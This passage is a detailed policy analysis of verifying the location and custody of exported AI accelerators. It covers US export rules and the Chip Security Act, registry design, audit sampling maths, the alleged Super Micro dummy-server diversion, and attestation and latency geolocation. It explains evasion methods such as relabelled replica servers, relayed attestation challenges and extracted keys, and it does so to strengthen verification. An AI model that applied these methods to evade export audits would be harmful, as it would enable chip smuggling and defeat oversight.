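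Avellar and Grunewald propose using this paperwork to trace a random sample of chips. The checker would compare the licence and invoice with the carrier's tracking data, the bill of lading (the transport document that lists the goods and the parties) and the warehouse's record of receipt. They rate the method's effectiveness as low. People can forge documents and hide behind shell companies, and following every chip through the scattered network of resellers would be impractical. They would limit the check to direct sales by US companies and their foreign subsidiaries, and expect it to work only against offenders of low to moderate sophistication.

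Until November 2026, one group of recipients had to keep a running inventory. In October 2024 the Bureau created a scheme for overseas data centres, described in Mondaq's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway*. A data centre that passed a review of its physical and computer security could receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, according to Avellar and Grunewald, it had to maintain inventory logs and report twice a year. This was the closest thing in US export law to the registry described here. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed the scheme, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a guide to the changes by the law firm Holland & Knight.

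The general record-keeping rules do not fill the gap because they do not cover inventory logs. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the Bureau could extend the rules to include these logs. They also envisage the Bureau making verification a condition of an export. Such a condition could require a registry for the example's 2,048 accelerators without waiting for an international agreement.

### The rule of November 2026

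The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, deals mainly with who uses the chips. A supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give companies headquartered in China, or in certain other restricted countries, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed in US export rules. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a TechCrunch estimate that this equals roughly 750 H100s or H200s. If the example's accelerators are H200s, the recipient would pass the threshold by renting out about 37% of them to such companies, without moving any boards.

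The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre later starts providing that much computing to a restricted company, the change counts as a transfer that needs authorisation, even if the current owner had no part in the original shipment, according to *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) by the law firm Katten. Suppliers that ship without a licence must tell recipients about this requirement in writing. Katten also advises data centres to track how much computing they allocate to each group of customers across linked sites. The registry's position and status fields would not record this, so permitted use has to be checked against a separate record of customers.

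The rule also requires suppliers to collect evidence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the Bureau expects them to obtain and keep records of a foreign data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls those customers. If the data centre refuses, the supplier must resolve the matter before going ahead.

Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because the Bureau considers the risk of diversion there too high. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes an exemption for recipients with a US headquarters or US parent if the exporter files monthly reports. Katten adds that each report is due by the first business day of the month after the transaction. If the example's data centre were in Malaysia, exporting its 2,048 accelerators would therefore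 require a licence for a Malaysian recipient and a monthly report for an American one. The report is filed soon after the transaction, so it would not show whether the recipient sold forty accelerators two years later.

The Bureau may not have the power to do all this. It had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau had itself supported a bill to extend its authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. This doubt applies more to the control on computing services than to the older power to license exports of physical chips, so a registry attached to export licences would have a firmer legal basis.

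The same rule deleted a US export control on model weights, which was part of a 2025 regulation that the government had never enforced. A provider that wants a recipient to account for weights will now probably have to require this in the contract.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require more than the Bureau does. A congressional committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. The Act's options for compliance include on-site audits, certification by companies and location pings, which use the delay in a chip's reply to estimate its distance. Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg in December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet passed this one when she reported, so the Act was not yet law.

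As Eastland describes it, the Act would direct the Commerce Department to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The department could therefore choose either. An inventory mechanism could be anything from a registry of the kind described above, with identifiers, countersignatures and a log that the recipient cannot edit, to an annual letter in which the recipient certifies that nothing is missing. The letter would add little evidence if the recipient were dishonest. Location pings cannot show who owns a chip or why it has stopped responding, so an auditor would need replacement and scrapping records to explain a missing response.

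An industry group that includes NVIDIA had objected that chip tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. NVIDIA has since weakened that objection. According to Eastland, the company announced in December that it would require customers outside the United States that rent out AI computing to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for US government audits.

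### Cost, secrecy and other people's territory

The registry proposals differ mainly in how much they would add to the registry itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes starting with unique identifiers and a chip registry, then adding a chain of custody with random audits, and only then special hardware features on the chips. This order makes sense because random audits need a registry to sample from, and new hardware features would not help with chips already sold. Under the proposal, states could eventually import advanced chips only if they had a certified system for regulating the most capable AI.

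Cost is the most practical objection. The Bureau has a small budget and outdated technology, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million requested for fiscal year 2027 would fully close the gap. They would move much of the checking to exporters and accredited private auditors, although no accreditation system exists yet. The clerical work is modest, because nine replacements a year in the example require only eighteen entries, one for each board removed and one for each installed. The start of the supply chain is also easy to cover, because many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies each. Most of the expense would come from covering small resellers and visiting distant buildings at the other end of the chain.

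Sellers are also reluctant because a registry could expose them to liability, though they are less likely to mention this reason. Under current US law, a manufacturer or server builder is generally not liable for what happens after a distributor resells its chips unless it knew of the diversion, and a registry would give it that knowledge. If the entries showed a customer reselling every shipment within a month, the seller could hardly claim to have noticed nothing. US guidance already forbids exporters from deliberately avoiding such warning signs, so the fact that a registry would reveal them is an argument for having one.

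A more serious worry is that a complete registry would reveal how much computing hardware every company and government owns and where it is, which would interest competitors, thieves and military planners. To keep this secret, the central registry could store only a hash of each entry, while the recipient and the provider keep the entry itself and show it to an auditor on request. The hashed data would have to include a long random number, because serial numbers are easy to guess and anyone could otherwise hash likely ones until they found a match. However, this arrangement would also stop the registry from noticing that two holders had declared the same chip. A regulator would have to weigh secrecy against detecting duplicates, and could reasonably keep the identifiers readable while hiding the chips' locations.

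Sovereignty objections arise because the records and buildings are in other countries. Avellar and Grunewald warn that tracing chips owned by a foreign company may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments. Some governments will cooperate on their own terms. Wong said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but it tracks the chips deployed in its data centres and can facilitate American checks, as it did in June 2025 at the data-centre company Megaspeed. National registries that share a format for identifiers would suit such governments better than a single registry in Washington. Each government would keep its own entries, and a chip that crossed a border would have to be removed from one registry and added to the other.

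In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said that the United States had asked the country to monitor every shipment of NVIDIA chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Reportedly Pushing Malaysia to Watch for Illegal Exports of US Chips* (2025). In November 2026 the trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Power use provides a rough check on the declared imports. If each of the example's 256 servers draws 10 kilowatts at full load, the site should be able to reach about 2.6 megawatts. A much lower peak would suggest idle or absent machines, though this check would not reveal nine missing accelerators.

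A few weeks later the minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked the United States for a list of companies importing NVIDIA chips, so that Malaysia could create registry records and watch for onward shipments. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told parliament, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. US agencies hold export filings that could provide some of this information, but withhold them from the public for commercial and national-security reasons.

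## Inspecting the hardware: counts, samples and dummy servers

A registry entry records that accelerator 417 is in server 53, but someone has to inspect the server to confirm it. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective, but they would reserve it for high-risk exports because it takes so much labour.

### A visit, step by step

Avellar and Grunewald propose that the recipient first give the auditor the export licence, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, and the logs that record the chips' arrival. The recipient would also name in advance everyone who will accompany the inspectors, so that the inspectors can check credentials at the door and catch impostors. In the case against three men affiliated with Super Micro, prosecutors allege that one defendant attended an inspection posing as an assistant from a local law firm.

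The auditor should choose which accelerators to check only after arriving, because a recipient that knew the sample a week ahead would need just those few to be genuine. The choice also has to be random, made with dice or the auditor's own laptop, because an escort who suggests starting with a convenient aisle may have prepared it.

Next the auditor finds each chosen accelerator at its listed rack and slot and reads its identifier. The escort may say that a server is running a customer's job or is under repair, and offer the machine next to it. The auditor should refuse the swap and treat the accelerator as not found until the recipient produces it. If a tenth of the accelerators are gone, a sample of 29 will contain about three of the missing ones, so three believable excuses could hide the loss.

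The auditor then tests that the hardware works, looks for signs that somebody has moved the stickers, and takes photographs stamped with the time and place.

Finally, the auditor should reconcile the findings with the registry. Some mismatches will be unlogged repairs. If there are nine of those in a year, a sample of 284 would include one on average. But one unexplained gap in a sample of 29 is consistent, at 95% confidence, with between about 2 and about 360 missing accelerators. The auditor should then check the manufacturer's service records and, if they don't explain the gap, count everything.

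### How many accelerators to check

Checking all 2,048 accelerators at ten minutes each would take one person about 340 hours. Checking a sample would take far less time, and the auditor can calculate what it is likely to miss.

Let *N* be the number of accelerators on the list, *D* the number missing and *n* the number sampled. Write *C(a, b)* for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The auditor can draw *C(N, n)* different samples, all equally likely, and *C(N − D, n)* of them happen to contain no missing accelerator. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

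*P = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n).*

For the example, *N* is 2,048, and these are the smallest samples that give at least a 95% chance:

| Accelerators missing | Share of the total | Sample needed | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (one from each server) | 12.5% | 23 | 4 hours |
| 205 | 10% | 29 | 5 hours |
| 40 | 2% | 147 | 25 hours |
| 20 | 1% | 284 | 47 hours |
| 1 | 0.05% | 1,946 | 324 hours |

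An auditor needs only a morning to expose a recipient that has sold a large part of the shipment. Small leaks also occur and are much harder to find. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips between July 2025 and January 2026. If all 56 had come from the example's data centre, the auditor would have needed to check 106 accelerators for a 95% chance of noticing the loss.

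The required sample depends mostly on the share of accelerators missing and hardly at all on the total number. If 10% are missing, 29 checks would be enough whether the total is 2,048 or 200,000. Large data centres therefore need fewer checks per accelerator than small ones.

Accelerators come eight to a server, so an auditor can draw servers at random and read all eight accelerators in each. If a recipient took 20 accelerators from 20 different servers, opening 35 servers gives a 95% chance of finding a gap. If the same 20 came from only three servers, the auditor would have to open 162 for the same chance. Drawing individual accelerators avoids this dependence on where the gaps are, but the 284 accelerators needed for the same chance would be spread over about 179 of the 256 servers. To detect small thefts, it makes sense to combine a quick look at every chassis with a random draw of the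 accelerators inside.

### The Super Micro case

All these figures are valid only if auditors notice that an accelerator is missing when they check its slot. US prosecutors have described a scheme designed to keep auditors from noticing.

In March 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the server builder Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The details below are allegations. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed executives at a company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", to order servers containing restricted GPUs as though for its own use. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth between 2024 and 2025. It had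 a logistics firm repack servers in unmarked boxes and ship them to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

The defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replica servers for the manufacturer's compliance team in the places where Company-1 claimed to store its purchases. Some of these dummies stood in a rented warehouse for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same dummies, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial number stickers, and repacked the dummies in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them.

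The indictment also alleges attempts to influence or deceive the auditors. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarises allegations that Chang helped manage access during audits, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for all its servers. The television station KEYT reported an allegation that Sun photographed and filmed staged servers for a compliance auditor who was off site, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for.

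Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gives his sentencing date as 8 September 2027. His plea does not establish the guilt of Liaw or Chang. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang had not appeared in court by October, Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. The court has delayed Liaw's trial to March 2027, according to MLex's *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*.

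Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. In August the company said a board-led investigation had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme (Gerut, 2026). Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. Its Home Affairs Ministry complained in November that Super Micro had given only limited cooperation, which the company disputes, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

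### The chance that a fake fails the test

Let *q* be the chance that the auditor's test exposes a substitute when the auditor happens to pick one. Each draw picks a substitute with chance *D/N* and exposes it with chance *qD/N*, so over *n* draws the chance of exposing at least one is about

*P ≈ 1 − (1 − qD/N)ⁿ.*

The formula treats each draw as independent, which is accurate enough for small samples but slightly understates the chance of detection for large ones. If a tenth of the accelerators are fakes, the auditor again needs 29 checks with *q* = 1, and 59 with *q* = 0.5. With *q* = 0, the auditor has no chance of detecting a fake, even by checking all 2,048 accelerators.

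An auditor who only read stickers in the warehouse that prosecutors describe would have had a *q* close to zero. Thousands of checks would have produced thousands of matches, and checking more stickers would have made the auditor more confident in the wrong answer.

Doubling the sample is therefore a poor way to make up for a weak test. Suppose the auditor reads the sticker on each of 59 accelerators but has time to power up only every second one. Only the 30 or so that it powers up help it detect dummies, so it would have done as well to pick 29 and test each of them properly.

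The formula can also overstate the chance of detection. It assumes that each fake has an independent chance of being caught, as when an inspector overlooks half of all re-glued stickers. But a recipient will usually build its fakes to one design, which the test either exposes or doesn't. If the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that its test works against that design, no sample, however large, will raise the chance of detection above 50%. Adding a different kind of test therefore helps more than repeating the same test on more items.

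| Test on a sampled server | Non-working replica with copied labels | Working computer programmed to report false serial numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Read the stickers | Missed | Missed |
| Examine the stickers for re-gluing | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught |
| Open the lid and look at the boards | Caught if the shell is empty | Caught if the accelerators are absent |
| Switch it on and read the serial numbers by software | Caught | Missed |
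| Switch it on and time a heavy calculation | Caught | Caught if it has no comparable accelerators |
| Ask each accelerator to sign a fresh challenge | Caught | Caught, unless it can relay the challenge to the real chip |

Switching on a single server would have exposed the alleged dummies. If nine in ten servers in the warehouse were dummies, an inspector who picked three at random would have found all three genuine about once in a thousand tries. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using serial numbers as a quick screen, then confirming with a cryptographic check of a powered-on chip, which takes longer.

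A warehouse doesn't have the power supply and cooling of a data centre, but an auditor could seal a few randomly chosen boxes and have them installed somewhere that does. AI servers earn money only when they run, so a customer that says it bought hundreds of millions of dollars' worth in spring should also be able to explain why they are still in boxes in winter. The alleged false leases suggest that somebody expected to have to explain this.

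### How long a diversion goes unnoticed

An inspection that misses a diversion in January may still catch it in April. Suppose the auditor visits every *T* months, draws a fresh random sample each time, and has the same chance *p* of detecting the diversion at each visit. If the diversion happens at a random moment between visits, the next visit is on average *T*/2 months away. Detection takes an average of 1/*p* visits, so there are on average 1/*p* − 1 further intervals to wait. The mean delay is

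*T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2).*

A recipient that knows the inspection schedule would sell the chips the day after a visit rather than at a random moment. This would raise the average wait until the next visit from half an interval to a whole one, and the mean delay to *T/p*.

With 20 accelerators missing and a test that always exposes a fake, an auditor who can afford about 284 checks a year could divide them in several ways:

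| Schedule | Accelerators checked per visit | Chance of detection per visit | Mean delay, random timing | Mean delay, diversion just after a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 284 | 95% | 6.6 months | 12.6 months |
| Quarterly | 71 | 51% | 4.4 months | 5.9 months |
| Monthly | 24 | 21% | 4.2 months | 4.7 months |

Replacing one large visit with four small ones shortens the delay considerably, though each small visit has only an even chance of finding anything. Increasing the number from four to twelve shortens the delay much less and triples the travel. A quarterly schedule looks like a sensible compromise for a single risky site.

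The delay matters because twenty accelerators that go missing unnoticed for a year will have done a year's computing for somebody else, which later detection cannot undo. A weaker test also lengthens the delay. As *q* approaches zero, so does *p*, and the mean delay grows without limit.

### Short notice and several sites

Prosecutors say the relabelling with the hair dryer happened before the Commerce Department's inspection. Preparing dummies and borrowing back chips that a buyer has already installed both take time. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections should therefore be random or come at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections do. The committee-approved version of the bill refers only to "periodic on-site audits or inventories", which doesn't clearly forbid surprise visits but doesn't require them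 either. The Commerce Department could settle the matter when it writes the detailed rules.

Avellar and Grunewald allow for unannounced inspections, but their first step requires the recipient to upload its inventory, floor plan and list of escorts before a visit, which reveals that a visit is coming. The recipient could instead keep those documents up to date, say by refreshing them every month, and name several possible escorts. The auditor could then arrive the next morning with a current list.

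How short the notice needs to be depends on what the recipient would have to move. Retrieving 200 accelerators from another country would probably take days, while fetching dummies from a nearby storeroom might take an hour. Short notice therefore works best when combined with a test that dummies fail. It does little for an auditor who reads only labels, because the recipient can keep dummies in the racks permanently.

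A recipient with several sites can also move the same hardware between them ahead of the auditor. Suppose the example's 2,048 accelerators were spread evenly over four data centres and the recipient had sold 512 of them, leaving enough to fill three sites. If the auditor visited one site a week, the recipient could truck in accelerators and relabel them overnight before each visit, and all four inspections would find the full 512. If four teams arrived on the same morning, a quarter of the accelerators would be missing, and 11 random checks across the four sites would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

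Simultaneous visits need more inspectors on one day, but not more total hours. It is cheaper for the auditor to put its own numbered seals on the servers at the first site and look for broken seals later. Asking accelerators for signatures also makes this trick harder, because one brought in from another site cannot sign as the one it replaces.

### Cameras, walkthroughs and random returns

Because visits are expensive, Avellar and Grunewald consider three substitutes. They rate two kinds of remote video as moderately effective and random return requests as highly effective.

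| Method | Main costs | What a dishonest recipient could stage |
|---|---|---|
| On-site visit | Travel, inspectors' time, escorts | Dummies and moved labels if nobody powers up the servers; false escorts |
| Fixed cameras | Installation and secure equipment, then little | A synthetic video feed; dummies that look right from outside |
| Auditor-directed walkthrough | A few hours of staff time on each side | Live footage of dummies; false readings on a screen |
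| Random return request | Shipping, spare boards, secure storage and trained staff | A relabelled or replica board; a real one rushed back from abroad |

Arms control inspectors have used fixed cameras before. The International Atomic Energy Agency watches nuclear material with cameras in tamper-evident housings, and United Nations inspectors installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands in Iraq. For data centres, Avellar and Grunewald want each camera to have its own cryptographic certificate, so that the auditor knows which device sent the footage, and to be in view of at least one other camera. They also suggest adding laser scanners that detect movement around the guarded machines, because a forger would then have to defeat two different systems at once. The atomic agency's cameras are not for sale. Avellar and Grunewald name a commercial model that might serve instead,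 but they could not confirm that it records the time and location in its footage.

If a server was genuine when recording began, a camera can show that no one removed it between two visits. The camera is much less useful for establishing what is inside the chassis.

In a walkthrough, a member of the recipient's staff carries a camera and the auditor gives directions by video link. The auditor might ask to see a particular rack, have a server opened, or have someone hold up a newly invented code. Avellar and Grunewald designed these requests to defeat recorded or AI-generated video. The requests do show that the footage is live, but live footage can still show fake servers. Sun allegedly took photos and videos of fake servers for the absent auditor, which required no video forgery. It would be more useful for the auditor to ask staff to switch on a randomly chosen server and have its accelerators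 sign the auditor's challenge, which would make the video less important.

In a random return request, the auditor picks serial numbers from the registry, and the recipient has 24 to 48 hours to send those boards to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office by an established carrier. Staff there check each board and send it back. To limit disruption, the Bureau of Industry and Security could lend replacements from a reserve stock.

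Avellar and Grunewald argue that returns would add only a small fraction to the boards that data centres already swap because of faults. That is too optimistic if the aim is to test a single site. Recalling 29 accelerators a year, enough for a 95% chance of detecting a 10% diversion, would quadruple the number that the recipient in the example has to pull, from about nine to 38. Recalling two a year would hardly disturb the recipient but would have only a 19% chance of detecting the same diversion.

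Their argument holds much better for a whole country. At the same fault rate, a country with 200,000 listed accelerators would need about 900 replacements a year, and 29 random recalls would add about 3% to that number. Those recalls could detect the loss of a tenth of the country's accelerators, but not the loss of a tenth of those in one small data centre. They would suit the early focus on Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia that Avellar and Grunewald suggest, with follow-up visits to sites whose recalled boards don't arrive.

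The deadline is the weak part of the scheme. Singapore is about four hours from Hong Kong by air, so a courier could bring a board back within 48 hours and post it from the right city. The recipient would still have to persuade its customer to remove a working accelerator from a cluster every time the auditor asked for one. A 24-hour limit makes cheating harder, but more honest recipients would miss it. The auditor also needs a rule for boards that the recipient says have failed, because a failed board can still be shipped.

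### Sampled boards in the laboratory

A returned board has left the recipient's building, so the auditor can test it with its own power supply, computer and instruments. The recipient no longer controls the software that reads the serial number, and a replica that would pass a glance in a dim aisle is unlikely to pass a bench test. This brings *q* close to 1 for detecting substitutes. An on-site inspector can get the same benefit by sealing a few sampled boards and taking them away.

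The laboratory can also look for tampering. An examiner would photograph both sides of the board and compare them with photographs from the handover, looking for added parts, missing markings and remelted solder. X-rays show joints and wires hidden beneath components. The examiner can also read the firmware directly from its memory chip, rather than relying on the board's own output, and check the chip packages for traces of acid or cutting. The repair log would help, as would a few untouched boards from the same production batch for comparison.

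*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI systems against the most capable state attackers, includes counterfeit testing, physical inspection and tamper detection among its main supply-chain measures. These are meant to protect an AI company from compromised parts. An export auditor would apply the same checks to boards that the suspected party has held for years, which gives that party far more time to alter them than a thief in a shipping depot would have. There appears to be no published measurement of how often such checks detect skilled tampering with an AI accelerator, so nobody can yet reliably estimate *q* for tampering.

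Laboratory work is slow, and opening a package destroys the chip, so the samples will be small. If a laboratory tests five of 2,048 boards and finds all five clean, tampering on as many as 45% of the accelerators is still possible at 95% confidence, even if the laboratory never makes a mistake. Twenty-nine clean boards would lower that limit to about 10%.

Random sampling also detects diversion better than tampering. A recipient must sell a fair number of accelerators to profit, and each sale raises the chance that a random check will find one missing. But a recipient that wants to read the provider's weights out of a machine might need to alter only one board, and a random sample of 29 would include that board 1.4% of the time. To catch such tampering, the auditor should also select boards for specific reasons, such as an unexplained outage, a recent repair or firmware readings that differ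 from the rest.

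## Checking hardware remotely: attestation and location

A laboratory can examine a handful of boards and an inspector can check a few dozen a day, but an auditor could query all 2,048 accelerators over a network every morning. The auditor would use attestation, in which a chip uses a key held in its hardware to sign a report on its identity and firmware. The auditor can also time the reply to calculate the chip's maximum possible distance.

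### One attestation, step by step

To check accelerator 417, the auditor generates a random number, called the challenge, and sends it to server 53, which passes it to the accelerator. Server 53 belongs to the recipient and carries every message between the auditor and the accelerator.

Gu and colleagues worked out how an H100 produces an attestation report. The chip first runs code that is permanently fixed in it, which loads the first piece of replaceable firmware and checks NVIDIA's signature on that firmware. The chip then derives an attestation key from its fused secret and hashes of the firmware, so different firmware produces a different key. It signs a certificate for the attestation key with its permanent identity key. The chip then uses the attestation key to sign a report containing the driver and firmware versions and 64 measurements, each a hash of one component or setting. The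 signature must also cover the challenge, or the recipient could resend an old report.

The auditor then makes four checks:

1. The certificates lead back to the auditor's own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, and NVIDIA has not revoked any of them.
2. The signature is valid and covers the challenge that the auditor has just sent.
3. The identity certificate is the one that the baseline and the registry list for accelerator 417.
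4. The measurements match the reference values for approved firmware.

The fourth check uses signed files of reference values that NVIDIA publishes for its driver and firmware versions. The auditor's software reads the versions from the report, downloads the matching files, verifies their signatures and compares the hashes. An old firmware version with a known security hole would still pass, unless NVIDIA had withdrawn its reference values. The auditor should therefore keep a separate list of permitted versions and update it after each approved upgrade. The auditor should also check the registry for a memory repair before treating a mismatch as tampering.

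If all four checks succeed, the auditor knows that the response was produced with the key enrolled for accelerator 417 after the challenge was sent, and that it reported approved firmware. The auditor still doesn't know where the accelerator is, because the recipient could have forwarded the challenge to another country and returned a genuine response. The response also doesn't identify the user, and it covers only the moment of the check, so the accelerator could be switched off and moved an hour later.

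Gu and colleagues describe attestation as part of starting the H100's confidential mode. A mode change takes effect only when the GPU resets, so a recipient that normally runs without confidential mode might have to interrupt a job for each check. Leaving the mode on permanently also slows the work. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the slowdown on a server with eight B200s. Running a trained model was about 1% to 3% slower with well-configured software and 30% to 40% slower with poorly configured software, while training was 10% to 13% slower. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they did not measure how long attestation itself takes.

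### What a response time shows

No signal travels faster than light. If a reply arrives *t* seconds after the challenge left, the signal had at most *t*/2 seconds for each direction, so the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

*d ≤ c × t/2,*

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which would reduce the limit to 1,000 km. But a recipient could send part of the traffic by radio, which is nearly as fast as light in a vacuum, so an auditor who distrusts the recipient should use the larger figure.

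The auditor measures these times from landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known locations. Each landmark's measurement gives a circle that must contain the chip, so with several landmarks the chip must be where the circles overlap. Suppose the example's data centre is in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore, and the auditor has a landmark in Singapore. A reply within 2 milliseconds means the chip is within 300 km of the landmark. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so even a 12-millisecond reply would rule out China.

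If the recipient had moved accelerator 417 to Shenzhen and left a machine in Johor to forward the challenge, the reply would take at least 17 milliseconds. The recipient can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but it can't send the reply early because it can't predict the challenge.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could reduce response times by using private fibre lines and fast connections. This would fool an auditor who estimated distance from the usual speed of internet traffic, which is slowed by detours and queues, but not one who used the speed of light, which no line can exceed. However, using the speed of light gives a larger circle of possible locations.

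A slow reply proves very little, because it could come from a distant chip, a congested network or a recipient deliberately adding delay. The auditor therefore needs a rule for replies that stay slow, such as requiring an inspection after a week without a fast reply. Avellar and Grunewald also point out that an adversary who takes over a landmark can report false times.

Alpay and Alpay tested the timing method on rented machines. A machine in Sofia measured its own delay to 48 landmarks and got replies from 30. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and the method ruled out nine of eleven false locations but not Reykjavik. They located a B200 much more precisely by having 169 volunteer-run probes around the world measure the delay to it. One probe reported an impossibly short time, apparently because its registered location was wrong, and they discarded it. The other 168 placed the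 machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre. For an older V100 GPU, which was farther from the nearest reliable probe, the error was up to 270 km. Export enforcement would therefore need landmarks close to the data centres it covers.

These tests timed the server's network connection, not a signed reply from the GPU. They show how precisely timing can locate a machine when its owner cooperates, but they show less about cases where the owner has put a forwarding machine in the city where the hardware is supposed to be.

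### If somebody copies the key

The distance limit applies to whatever holds the device key. If the key exists only inside accelerator 417, the auditor has located accelerator 417. But if somebody has extracted the key and loaded it into a decoy, the decoy can stay in Johor and answer every challenge within 2 milliseconds while the real accelerator runs in Shenzhen.

Researchers with physical access have extracted attestation keys from some processors. The cases that *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) cites involve Intel CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run a server. They do not show that someone could extract the key from an NVIDIA GPU, whose key is in separate hardware, though a recipient would have years to try.

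The CPU results matter more to an auditor who relies on software running on the recipient's CPU than to one who verifies the GPU's report on their own computer. In the latter case, someone who can forge a CPU report still cannot produce the GPU's signature.

In Tee and Happel's proposal, the landmark times how long the chip takes to return its physical fingerprint instead of a signature, but the fingerprint takes about 2.9 seconds to compute. In that time, light could make a round trip to a point 435,000 km away, farther than the Moon, so the auditor has to subtract the usual computing time before estimating the chip's distance.

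Any uncertainty in that computing time then becomes uncertainty about distance. If it varies by 1%, or 29 milliseconds, the distance could be wrong by

*300,000 km/s × 0.029 s / 2 = 4,350 km.*

That would include Shanghai if measured from Singapore. To reduce the error to 300 km, the auditor would need to know the computing time to within 2 milliseconds, or about 0.07%. Tee and Happel recognise the problem but have not published a measurement of how much the computing time varies.

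A decoy with a copied key could still defeat a scheme that uses the key for a fast location check and the fingerprint for a separate identity check. It could answer the fast check itself and forward the slow one to the real accelerator. Forwarding would add 17 milliseconds, which would be hard to notice in a check that takes 2.9 seconds. Alpay and Alpay suggest that their map of memory delays would stop forwarding, but a machine in the middle could return a saved copy of the map.

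Slow signatures cause a similar problem. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that manufacturers could store the keys for location checks in a trusted platform module (TPM, a small security chip) or something similar. But a signed report from a physical TPM takes about 550 milliseconds, according to figures cited in *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026). A better design would use the slow report once to certify a temporary key inside the accelerator, and then time a quick calculation with that key.

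### Tying a machine to its keeper

Several proposals, so far only for CPUs, are designed to establish who has physical access to a machine rather than to stop that person from extracting a key. Rezabek and colleagues combine the CPU's attestation with a second signed statement from the server's TPM, whose certificate comes from the cloud provider. They built a prototype on Google's servers with Intel processors. With this method, a bank's customer could confirm that the bank's software runs in Google's cloud, for example, and not on a machine in a stranger's house.

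Sakurai's design does not use a TPM. The organisation that manages a server reads the CPU's unique number and signs a certificate for it, which it can revoke when it sells or retires the machine. A verifier performs the usual attestation, then checks that the number in the report matches the one in the certificate. The extra step took about 5 milliseconds on Intel processors. Sakurai also tested the design on AMD processors and, because no production hardware existed, on an emulated Arm system. Intel already offers a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD has one intended for cloud providers.

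Both designs assume that the organisation is honest. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud provider caught attacking its own machines would lose far more in reputation than it could gain. Sakurai excludes attacks by anyone with physical access to the organisation's machines. These assumptions are reasonable for a bank that rents servers from Google, but in an export audit the organisation with physical access is the recipient, so its certificate is only another promise from the party under suspicion. The certificate would have to come from someone independent, perhaps the building's landlord or an auditor who has just inspected the site.

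A CPU certificate also doesn't cover the GPUs in the same server. The recipient could remove all eight accelerators from server 53, and the CPU would still pass its checks. A countersigned registry entry can serve much the same purpose for GPUs, because it ties each accelerator's certificate to a site and an owner.

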